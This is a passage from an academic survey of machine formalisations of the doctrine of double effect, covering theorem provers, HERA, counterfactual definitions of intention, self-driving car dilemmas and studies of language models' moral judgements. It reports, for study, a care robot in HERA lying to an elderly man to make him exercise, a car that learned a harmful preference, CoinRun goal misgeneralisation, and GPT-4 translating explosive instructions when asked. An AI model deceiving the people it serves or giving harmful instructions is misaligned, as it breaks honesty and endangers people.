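The computer did all this quickly. Γ contained 39 statements for the switch and 38 for the push, and no simulation of events took much more than a second. The prover then took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together, and it checked F4 in 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

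The program derives the agent's intention from a duty, not from the agent's plan. The user enters a statement that the agent ought to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turns a duty that the agent recognises into an intention. Nothing in Γ gives the agent any other intention, so the person who pushes and the person at the switch both pass F3b. The verdicts differ only because of F4, which refers to neither intention nor belief. The simulations show that the deletion test can separate these two cases, but not that the doctrine needs a logic of intention.

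The logic also cannot represent persistence, Bratman's second mark of intention, because it does not allow for agents who fail to carry out their intentions, a limitation Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge.

### Whether the benefit formula counts prevented deaths

F2, as printed, gives the wrong answer for the switch. Diverting the trolley starts one bad state, the third person's death, which contributes −1 at every moment. It ends no bad state, because the two people on the main track are still alive when the agent acts. The total of −1 per moment is below the threshold, so the act should fail. If we counted only the trolley's course, which the switch changes directly, the total would be 0, still too low.

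We get the reported verdict only if we treat the two prevented deaths as if the act had ended them. The formula then subtracts their value of −2 from the −1 for the third person, which gives −1 − (−2) = +1 per moment. This is above 0.5.

F3a needs the same generous reading. Nothing in the simulations has a positive value, so the only good effect an agent could intend is the end of something bad, and the only candidates for that are two deaths that never happen.

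The error is probably in the printed formula, not the program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each simulation with and without the act, and comparing the two runs would show one death instead of two. But counting prevented deaths requires predicting what will happen if the agent does nothing. That is easy on a model railway with two tracks and much harder in a hospital. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their system cannot handle uncertainty.

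They suggest that moving H further into the future produces stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of F4, because the prover has to rule out harmful means over a longer period. But it can make F2 easier to pass, because F2 sums over moments. A benefit of 0.1 per moment totals exactly 0.5 after five moments, which falls short of the threshold, and 0.6 after six, which exceeds it.

### Which cases the deletion test gets wrong

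The test has an advantage with the closeness problem because it deletes a person and not just his death. Bennett's terror bomber could say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead. But if the test deletes the civilians, nobody is there to seem dead and morale does not fall, so the test still counts their deaths as a means. In this respect it resembles Quinn's question of whether the agent needs to involve the victims.

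Unfortunately, deleting a person also deletes everything else about him. If we remove Dr Reed's patient, nobody is left whose pain she could relieve, so the patient's death counts as a means and the injection fails the test. Eleazar's act, which Mangan himself gives as an example of a permissible one, fails for the same reason. Without Eleazar, nobody kills the elephant, so his death counts as his means of killing it.

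Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test becomes less intuitive when the same object appears in both effects; their example is hitting a window with a bat. They regard the definition as a first attempt that is good enough for the trolley experiments. But the problem with shared objects is a serious limitation for a test of double effect, because in medical cases a drug often helps and harms the same person. The group wrote a separate formal model for self-sacrifice, which is listed among the publications of their laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RAIR Lab, 2022).

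The test is too lenient when the victim is himself the obstacle. If an attacker were absent, his target would be safe, so the test counts killing him in self-defence as a side effect, as Aquinas would have wanted. Bringsjord and colleagues apply the doctrine to a case of this kind, imagining software that locks a murderer's gun but lets the police shoot him to save four officers. Their prover took less than a second to show that the software must lock the murderer's gun, and three seconds to show that it must leave the police's guns unlocked.

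But if we delete the man who blocks the cave in Foot's example, the explorers can walk out, so his death counts as a side effect too. When a surgeon crushes a child's head to save the mother, the child's death also counts as a side effect, because without the child there would be no obstruction. Traditional defenders of double effect forbid both acts. The deletion test detects whether an agent benefits from the victim's presence, but in both cases the victim is an obstacle.

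### The claim to cover triple effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect "subsumes" Kamm's doctrine of triple effect through the clause about means. They describe Kamm's doctrine as permitting harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. They mention Loop as the kind of case the doctrine was meant to explain, but they did not simulate it.

The clause about means, F4, forbids diverting the trolley onto the looping track, which Kamm wanted to permit. If we delete the man on that track, the trolley comes round and kills the others, so his death is a means to saving them.

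Perhaps they meant that a user can obtain triple effect by dropping F4 and keeping the other clauses, but this would permit too much. Diverting the trolley in Loop would pass, since it saves more people than it kills and Γ contains no statement that the agent intends the man's death. They report that their two simulated cases differ only in F4, so without it pushing the man would also pass, and Kamm does not permit that.

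The user could prevent this by classifying pushing as forbidden, or by adding a statement that the person who pushes intends to hit the man. Either addition would produce Kamm's verdicts, but the user would have settled the moral question before running the prover.

To represent acting because of an effect, in Kamm's sense, the calculus would need a way to record an agent's reasons. The user might enter the agent's primary goal separately from the other good effects, and the prover could then apply the deletion test to that goal alone. The prover would also have to check that the harm solves only a problem that the act itself creates.

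On Kamm's description of Loop, the primary goal is to keep the trolley from hitting the five from the front. Turning the trolley achieves this even if we delete the man, so his death is not a means to it. In Footbridge, if we delete the man, nothing stops the trolley from hitting the five. The revised test would therefore permit turning the trolley in Loop and forbid pushing the man in Footbridge.

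F3a would also have to change. Under a note attached to it, the benefit must still exceed the threshold when the intended effect is the only good effect counted. In the simulations only deaths have value, so avoiding a collision from the front is worth nothing by itself and could not outweigh the man's death. A program for triple effect would have to count the five lives even though saving them depends on a harm that the agent supposedly does not intend.

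Even with these changes, the result would depend on how the user described the goal. If the user entered "the five survive", the same test would forbid the diversion in Loop. If the user entered Norcross's parody of Kamm, in which the bystander speeds the trolley up so that it will not hit the five at its original speed, the program would permit speeding it up. Logic can show exactly which description of the goal Kamm needs, but not whether that description is reasonable.

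The RAIR Lab lists a 2018 paper by Peveler, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, "Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect". The title suggests that they no longer considered the 2017 system complete.

### Deleting the harm instead

Other researchers had already formalised double effect. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Martin Mose Bentzen published a mathematical model of a simple version of the doctrine in 2016, but without a program to run it. Two other groups used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

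Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia combined a simplified event calculus with a model of causation so that a program could reason about an agent's responsibility for what happens. They deliberately avoided asking what would have happened otherwise. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya do ask this, and use the answer to decide whether a harm is a means. In *Modeling morality using logic programming* (2016), they also model trolley cases with Acorda, a system that combines constraints on what is acceptable with preferences among possible scenarios.

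The HERA project (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") turned Bentzen's work into software for robots. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a robot called IMMANUEL that can judge an act by several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, and explain the results aloud. The programmer supplies a diagram of causes and effects in which each event either happens or does not. HERA counts a harm as a means if the good effect would not have occurred without it.

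HERA avoids the problem with F2 by giving prevented deaths a value of their own. In its version of Switch, one person's death is worth −1 and the survival of the five is worth +5, so diverting the trolley scores 4.

In another example, a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr Smith, tells him falsely that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. HERA gives his false belief a value of −1 and his health +5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. Double effect forbids it, because the false belief is the means of improving his health.

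That verdict seems reasonable, but the rule behind it is too strict. HERA treats every effect with a negative value as a bad effect, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do. It would therefore forbid a life-saving amputation, which is also a problem for Mangan's wording. A programmer could avoid this by giving the loss of the leg a value of zero, but then the loss would not count against the operation at all.

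HERA also permits the crew of an overloaded boat to throw the heaviest person overboard to save the other three. Lindner and colleagues explain that he would have drowned anyway if the boat had sunk, so throwing him overboard does not cause his death in HERA's sense. By the same reasoning, Dr Moss would not cause his patient's death, because her disease was about to kill her. To avoid this result, the programmer would have to represent dying now and dying tonight as different events, and HERA cannot detect when this is necessary.

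Double effect also does not protect a robot against bad values. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether humans approve of cakes or of deaths. If deaths are good, killing satisfies all of HERA's conditions for double effect. The robot starts with a 50% degree of belief that killing is permissible. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, its degree of belief falls to 20%.

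In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended the approach to plans with several steps. Their test deletes the harmful effect from some or all of the steps that produce it and checks whether the agent still reaches the goal.

The test has to try different combinations of steps. Suppose a plan makes an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. The object stays visible if we remove the light from only one step, so we have to remove it from both to discover that the light is a means. But if someone presses a light switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change whether the light ends up on, while removing just one does.

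The number of combinations doubles each time the effect occurs again. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every plan. Checking that a plan leads to the best possible outcome, as their version of utilitarianism requires, is probably even harder.

They also criticise a rule that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched for planning programs, because it ignores such combinations. The rule has a simpler fault too. It counts a harm as a means only if one action requires the harm and a later action produces the good effect, so it leaves out a harm required only by the action that produces the good effect.

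Deleting the harm rather than the person gives the traditional verdict on Dr Reed, because morphine relieves the pain whether or not the patient dies sooner. But it brings back the closeness problem. In their model of Footbridge, the man is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". If we delete "dead on the track", he remains on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means.

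Suppose the programmer had instead recorded the man's location and whether he is alive as separate facts. If we deleted only his death, he would still be on the track and his body would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect, as Bennett said of the terror bomber's victims. The push would fail the check only because Lindner and colleagues also entered pushing as a bad act in itself, with a value of −1. What counts as a means therefore depends on which variables the programmer chooses, and the logic has no rule for choosing them.

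### Work since then

Few computer scientists have worked on double effect. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers about ethical principles in computing and found three that applied it: one by Berreby and colleagues, the 2017 theorem-proving system, and the 2019 work on plans. *Embedded ethics* also presents a formal model of the doctrine for a dilemma about a drone.

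The theorem-proving system appears to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work formalises other moral theories. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's principle of universal law, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the philosopher John Horty's formal theory of reasons to propose machines that learn to act on moral reasons. Such a theory might suit triple effect better than a logic of intention, since Kamm distinguishes the different ways a fact can be a reason for acting.

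*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution, or written set of principles, that states double effect in ordinary English. The constitution is for an AI agent that follows strict moral rules. Under one article, intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, while foreseeing it as a side effect is "potentially permissible". This is much easier to write than F1 to F4 and avoids their mistakes about patients and prevented deaths, but the article gives no test for telling a means from a side effect.

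## A self-driving car: defining intention for a machine that states no goals

The theorem prover derived the agent's intention from a duty the user had entered. A car that has learned to drive from data contains no such entry, so anyone checking it for double effect must find its intentions another way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two self-driving cars to show why the check must consider intentions. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One is an ordinary car that hits the dog only to spare the person. The other, a hunting car, has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. Only the ordinary car complies with double effect, although the two swerves would look identical to a witness.

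The cars resemble Dr Reed and Dr Moss. Even someone who agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions do not affect permissibility has a reason to find out what a car intends, because the hunting car may encounter a dog on an empty road tomorrow, and every car with the same software has the same preference.

### What a checker has to read

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that a checker can determine, at any moment, what a system intends and what it must not do. They call this the gray-box requirement. A planning program nearly meets it, because its programmers gave it an explicit goal and need only add a ranking of permitted and forbidden acts. A black box that turns camera images into steering commands does not meet it, and they conclude that nobody can verify such a system.

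Many learning systems are trained to maximise a reward, a single number that measures how well things are going. The number does not show which parts of a result the system was aiming at. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking each state of the world into variables, scoring each one separately and naming some states as goals.

They also deny that utilities alone reveal intentions. Most people would value a million dollars highly, but they do not intend to win it, because they do not expect to. But low probability cannot be the whole explanation. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, he still intended to hit. Unlike a person without a lottery ticket, he has done something that he believes could bring about the result.

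A checker could ask the car, but would have to trust it to report honestly, and even an honest car might be unable to answer. Some systems use model-free reinforcement learning, in which they learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that such a system cannot by itself tell anyone what it is going to do. The paper argues that the system may still have intentions, but that somebody else must identify them by analysing causes and effects.

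### Taking an effect away

There is no agreed way to define intention for a machine that states no goals. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition of intention an open problem and notes that a standard textbook described the attempt as "the road to hell". The thesis proposes its own measure, an "intention quotient". Most of the definitions closest to double effect start from a diagram of the agent's choices and their consequences.

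Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use an influence diagram, in which arrows run from decisions to their effects and from effects to the agent's utility. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the plan that gives the agent the highest expected utility.
2. Find the best outcome that the agent can foresee from that plan, giving weight to how likely it is.
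3. Remove effects from the diagram and see whether the best plan changes. The smallest sets of effects whose removal changes it are intended.

In Switch, the bystander would still divert the trolley if the man were not going to die, so the death is a side effect. In Loop, the bystander would leave the trolley alone if it were not going to hit the man, so the bystander intends the collision. The bystander does not intend the death, because he would still divert the trolley if the man were going to survive the collision.

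The method examines whole plans, which is useful for a car. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine an agent who diverts a trolley towards five people, intending to use a second switch to send it down an empty track before it reaches them. The first switch looks terrible if judged alone. A car may likewise have to steer briefly towards a group of people to reach an empty lane behind them.

They tested the approach on 100 people, who read eleven stories in which a man called Hank diverts a trolley. The stories varied the number of people on each track, and some put Hank's brother on one of them. Participants said whether the act was permissible and whether Hank had acted in order to kill. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97, although it had five adjustable parameters. The experiment supports the claim that people infer a wish to kill when Hank sacrifices more people than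 he saves. But every story used the layout of Switch, in which the deaths are not a means of stopping the trolley, so the experiment does not test whether people identify harmful means in the way the diagrams do.

### Guaranteeing an effect instead

Another approach is to ask what the agent would do if the effect were going to happen anyway. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were certain to grow without water. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) build a definition on this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. An agent intends to affect certain variables if some other action would be at least as good for him when those variables were certain to take the values his action would give them.

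An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern therefore adds that the intended result must be the best of those the agent thinks possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (*The Reasons that Agents Act*, 2024) find a fault in this addition. Suppose an app recommends videos to keep a user watching. Its best possible result is that he falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether he does. On Halpern's definition, the app intends only that result and not the viewing that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues instead attach intention to particular outcomes in particular circumstances.

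Their full definition concerns an agent that follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. Let O be a set of variables and e a setting of all the chance factors. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e belongs to the set for every variable in O.
2. For some alternative policy π̂ in a reference set, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with Y fixed as under π).
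3. No smaller choice of Y, or of the settings, satisfies condition 2.

EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. "Fixed as under π" means that, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y has the value that π would have given it, even though the agent follows the alternative, π̂. If the agent would do just as well under π̂ once Y is fixed, then Y contains its reason for choosing π.

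### Brake, swerve or go straight

Suppose a person is standing in the road and a dog is beside it. If the car goes straight, it kills the person. If it brakes, it can't stop in time and injures the person. If it swerves, it misses the person and hits the dog.

Both cars score the person's death at −100, an injury at −40 and no harm at 0. The ordinary car scores hitting the dog at −5, and the hunting car scores it at +5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that two systems with the same utility function can differ in intention, but the scores here represent what each car is trying to maximise, not a moral scale that a checker applies to both. No outcome depends on chance, so there is only one setting to consider.

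| | Ordinary car | Hunting car |
|---|---|---|
| It swerves | −5 | +5 |
| It brakes | −40 | −40 |
| It goes straight | −100 | −100 |
| It brakes, but the person is guaranteed to be unharmed | 0 | 0 |
| It brakes, but the dog is guaranteed to be hit | −45 | −35 |
| It brakes, but both are guaranteed | −5 | +5 |

Both cars swerve because swerving gives each its highest score. For the ordinary car, guaranteeing the person's safety makes braking at least as good as swerving, because 0 is higher than −5, so the car intends to spare the person. Guaranteeing that the dog is hit does not make braking as good. Guaranteeing both outcomes does, but condition 3 excludes that pair because the person's safety is enough on its own, so hitting the dog is a side effect.

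For the hunting car, braking with only one of the guarantees scores 0 or −35, short of the +5 needed. With both guarantees it scores +5, so the car intends both to spare the person and to hit the dog. Going straight with the same guarantees never scores higher than braking, so including it doesn't change the result.

The definition therefore separates the cars as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted, but only because Y may contain several outcomes. Ward and colleagues begin with a simpler version that considers one outcome at a time, under which the hunting car would intend neither outcome. They expand it to cover cases like a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

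The settings matter when chance affects the outcome. If the person is sometimes quick enough to jump clear no matter what the car does, the car does not intentionally spare him on those occasions, because it can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence.

Under this definition, the hunting car intends to hit the dog because swerving would still be its best choice if the person were safe. Suppose that swerving also wore down the car's tyres, lowering its score for swerving by 6. That score would be −1, which is less than the 0 for braking with the person guaranteed to be safe. The car would then no longer intend to hit the dog, even though it would value hitting the dog as much as before. A regulator would want to know that the car's intention on this road depends on what it would do if no person were at risk.

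The choice of alternatives can also affect which intentions we attribute. In one of Halpern's examples, a man can save two strangers and ruin his new shoes, save one stranger and keep them clean, or do nothing. If he saves one and we compare this only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save that person. If we add the morally better option of saving both to the reference set, he also counts as intending to spare his shoes. A manufacturer could similarly hide a car's intention to protect its bumper by leaving the safest manoeuvre out of the comparison.

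### The party and the looping track

Halpern reports that the older definition gives the same results as his in the standard examples. The two definitions give different results for Kamm's host, who would not hold her party unless her friends felt indebted and helped to clean up. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to her and cleaning up alone is worth −15.

Without the friends' indebtedness, the party would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, and she would cancel it. The method of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a version of the counterfactual test, therefore implies that she intends them to feel indebted, whereas Kamm says she does not.

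Ward and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion as Kamm's. If the host could have the fun without a party, staying at home would be worth 10, the same as the party, so the fun alone satisfies condition 2. If her friends were going to feel indebted to her anyway, she would still want to hold the party, so she does not intend their indebtedness.

This seems to support triple effect, because a definition designed for machines yields the distinction that Kamm described. Loop is harder, because we have to ask whether the bystander would still divert the trolley if the man were certain to be hit anyway. It is unclear what that means, since the trolley cannot reach him unless somebody diverts it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises a similar worry about definitions that assign utilities to impossible situations, such as an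 insurance payment for a crash that never happened.

In Halpern's equations for Loop, the trolley stops whenever it hits the man. Kamm's description suggests different equations, in which the trolley can hit the five from the front if nobody diverts it, or from behind if somebody diverts it and nothing stops it. Suppose the deaths of the five count as −5 and the man's death as −1.

| | Halpern's equations | Equations based on Kamm's description |
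|---|---|---|
| The bystander diverts the trolley | −1 | −1 |
| He leaves it alone | −5 | −5 |
| He leaves it alone, but the man is guaranteed to be hit | −1 | −6 |

Under Halpern's equations, guaranteeing the collision makes leaving the trolley alone as good as diverting it, so the bystander intends to hit the man. Under the other equations, guaranteeing the collision does not make the two options equally good, because the trolley still kills the five from the front. Guaranteeing that the trolley will not hit them from the front does satisfy condition 2, because it raises the score for leaving the trolley alone to 0. This is the goal Kamm gives the bystander, and it does not include the collision.

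The definition can therefore support either side. Whoever writes the equations decides whether being hit from the front and being hit from behind count as separate outcomes, a difference that Liao and Pruss say no one has reason to care about. For a car, that would be an engineer, who probably wouldn't notice that the decision had moral consequences.

The closeness problem returns with the choice of variables, as it did for Lindner and colleagues. Halpern's bystander intends only to hit the man if hitting and killing are separate variables, but he intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern thinks the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine one without the other, which recalls Harman's pilot, who had never distinguished killing civilians from making them seem dead. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) divides intentions more finely, with a logic in which someone can intend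 one thing without intending another that he knows to be equivalent. This keeps foreseen side effects from counting as intended, but it also gives the terror bomber a formal way to claim that he did not intend the deaths.

### Testing a car from outside

Ward and colleagues also show how to study a system whose utilities nobody can read. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. If it does, that outcome was one of the system's reasons for its original behaviour.

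An engineer could test the two cars in a simulator by putting the dog on the verge and taking the person out of the road. The ordinary car would stay in its lane, while the hunting car would swerve. The cars behave identically only in the situation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe, so inferring a black box's intentions from its behaviour may be less hopeless than they suggest.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the system makes the best possible choice after every change to its surroundings, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. No real car meets the first condition perfectly. The observer also needs the right causal model and cannot try every combination of outcomes.

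They apply the test to an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained program, the program ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what the program did, although it had seemed to be after the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did go after them. A car that stops at every crossing in training might similarly be responding to the painted stripes rather than the people.

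The test can also mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it refused once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, removing a person from a simulated road might change how a car classifies the road, as well as whether anyone is in danger.

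### Side effects that a court would count

Ashton deliberately builds his definitions on law, because he thinks this more likely to protect programmers from legal action than a theory taken from psychology or ethics. An agent directly intends a result, on his account, if it meets these conditions:

- It could have acted otherwise.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- It foresees that its action can cause the result.
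- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

The second half of the last condition makes the definition much broader than a defender of double effect could accept. Under it, the ordinary car directly intended to hit the dog because it could have braked, which would have made hitting the dog less likely. Ashton defends the condition because it reflects what courts do when they cannot see into a defendant's mind. He also sees a danger in using it to control a machine, since a very safe autonomous vehicle "might otherwise decide to never leave the garage".

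Ashton treats near-certain side effects separately, as obliquely intended. His definition closely follows the English rule from *Woollin*, except that the side effect need only be virtually certain if the plan succeeds, a change that matters for machines. Suppose a bomb on an insured aircraft has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are unlikely, but he counts them as obliquely intended because they are virtually certain if the plan succeeds. A checker can apply this rule without knowing the agent's utilities, which makes it easier to use than any of the definitions of direct intent.

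It is also the wrong rule for double effect, because it treats the tactical bomber and the terror bomber alike. Ashton recognises that another principle must then excuse a surgeon who knowingly injures a patient to save her, and he mentions double effect and the legal defence of necessity. A car maker might reasonably use both kinds of definition, the broad one to find every harm that needs a justification and the narrow one to check whether the car was aiming at that harm.

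### Whose intention counts

On any of these definitions, a car's intention is a fact about its software. Double effect was meant for people deciding what to do, and several people have made decisions by the time a car crashes.

The philosopher Patrick Lin discusses a self-driving car on a narrow cliff road that can avoid a collision with a school bus only by driving over the edge, killing its occupant. Whether we consider the car's plan, the designer's or the owner's, the death would be a side effect, since driving over the edge would protect the bus just as well if the car were empty. But the people involved are in different moral positions. An owner who knows the car is programmed to do this and still rides in it has accepted the risk, rather as Eleazar did under the elephant. A child in the back seat has not accepted it, and the designer has accepted it only on behalf of strangers.

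Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that planning for crashes differs from a trolley case in three ways. Several groups of people make the plan in advance, whereas the bystander in a trolley case decides alone and at once. The planners have to consider who will be morally and legally responsible, which trolley cases set aside. They also have to weigh risks, because nobody knows exactly who will be on the road or what a collision will do to them.

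These differences make the designer's intention more important than the car's for deciding whether the rule is permissible. The designer can compare policies, give reasons for her choice and change her mind. The differences also make the rule's permissibility depend more on proportionality and less on the means principle. Crash rules seldom require using anyone's body to stop a vehicle, although a lorry with failed brakes might steer into the back of a car to slow itself down. More often, the designer is distributing risks that are side effects of getting people to their destinations. If she protects occupants by putting pedestrians at greater risk because this sells cars, she doesn't aim at anyone's death, but she may still act wrongly, as Foot's oil merchants did without aiming at death.

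*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. We could ask whether the manufacturer would have chosen a different crash rule if its sales had been guaranteed. If so, sales were a reason for the rule, even if the manufacturer advertised it as a safety measure.

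The hunting car acquired its preference for killing dogs in training, possibly without anyone at the company wanting it to, so the designer's intention is not enough to judge the case. Ashton discusses the legal gap this can leave. Someone who uses an algorithm as a tool for a crime is guilty of the crime. But if the algorithm learned the harmful behaviour by itself, its owner may not have intended it. Nor is the owner an accessory, because a person can be an accessory only if someone else has committed a crime, and in law an algorithm cannot commit one.

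Ashton does not think that intent in the machine proves intent in its owner, though the machine's intent could still be useful evidence. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an owner who chose not to test the car's intentions would find it harder to claim ignorance of them. When intent is judged also matters. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading software, the court considered at length the point at which to judge the programmer's intent. If a car continues to learn after its sale, the designer's state of mind at the factory may reveal little about the version that crashes.

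### How people judge a robot in the same position

People may not see the car as merely its designer's instrument. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), who gave people the same dilemma with either a human or a robot making the choice. People expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the good of several, and they blamed it more than the human when it did not.

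In follow-up studies published in 2016, Malle and colleagues again found that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. When the researchers added pictures, the difference appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. A self-driving car looks more like the mechanical robot, so its makers might expect complaints when it stays in its lane and several people die.

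These judgements concern blame and expectation more than permissibility, and the dilemma had the same structure as Switch, with the one death as a side effect. They do not show whether people would let a robot use somebody as a means. A designer who took them as permission to consider only the number of lives would go well beyond what the participants said.

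## Language models judging harm as a means and as a side effect

People can judge what a robot does in a trolley case, but a language model can make such moral judgements itself. It learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text, and its developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Nobody has to give it a definition of intention or a rule about means. If it still judges harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, it must have learned the difference in training, and it may be responding to different features of the stories than people do.

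### The side-effect effect in fine-tuned models

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether models share the asymmetry Knobe found with his chairman story. It used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

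The researchers collected 283 ratings of each story from the fine-tuned versions of three models, and another 283 from the pretrained versions, which were trained only to predict text. The last row of the table comes from a separate study in which 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, so it allows only a rough comparison.

| | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful side effects, after fine-tuning | Helpful side effects, after fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
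|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

A larger model, gemma-2-27b, had a gap of 0.39 before fine-tuning and 6.07 after, almost twice the gap in people. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is already latent in the text the models learn from, and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding consistent evaluations. That is plausible, but models are also poor at answering questions before fine-tuning, so their small gaps at that stage may be partly because their ratings hardly depended on the story.

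The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran each story through both versions of a model and replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's. At the most effective layer, this reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the effect lies in a small set of middle and late layers.

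The method does not quite support that conclusion. The activations at one layer depend on all the layers before it, so replacing them discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that point. This may undo other effects of fine-tuning. The patched models lost at most 1.5 percentage points on average across four standard tests, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, compared with 43% for the pretrained version.

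All 80 stories describe side effects, so the experiment does not show whether these models treat means differently from side effects. It does suggest that relying on the models to judge intentions carries the same risk of circular reasoning as relying on people.

### Stories that vary the role of the harm

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly older but more direct test. The researchers had GPT-4 write 50 situations in eight versions each. The versions varied in whether the harm was a means to something good or a side effect of it, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. The researchers gave ten of these situations, all with mild harms, to 100 people and to two models from 2023, GPT-4-0613 and Claude-2.1.

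People rated harm as a means less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect. The difference in permissibility was small, at 0.09, compared with 0.24 between harms the agent could have avoided and harms that would have happened anyway. Both models' average ratings differed in the same directions as people's. Their intention ratings were less informative because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

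These results suggest that the two models separated means from side effects, but the stories leave some doubt about how. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which residents cannot use in the meantime. The means version includes the phrase "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities". A model might give a lower rating because of those words, without working out what causes what. The residents' disappointment also does nothing to improve the facilities. Noor would renovate the park even if nobody minded, so on the counterfactual test the disappointment is a side effect in this version too.

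When GPT-4 wrote stories of harm as a means and harm as a side effect in one reply, it did not reliably keep the two kinds distinct, so Fränken and colleagues generated them separately and supervised that stage themselves. A model can therefore rate finished stories as people do and still fail to write the contrast those ratings are supposed to depend on.

### Levers, pushes and refusals

More recent models tend to treat Switch and Footbridge differently, as people do. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, including Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. In Switch, all ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. In Footbridge, nine left the man alone in more than half of their runs, even when instructed to put minimising the number of people harmed above everything else.

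As with people, this comparison cannot separate bodily contact from harm as a means, but another dilemma provides some evidence. The models also disobeyed the instruction when they would have had to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to save five others. The five would still need him out of the boat if he could swim to shore, so on the counterfactual test his death is a side effect. The models' answers therefore seem to depend more on how direct the violence is than on whether the death is a means of saving the others. This is not conclusive, since many defenders of double effect would also forbid throwing him out.

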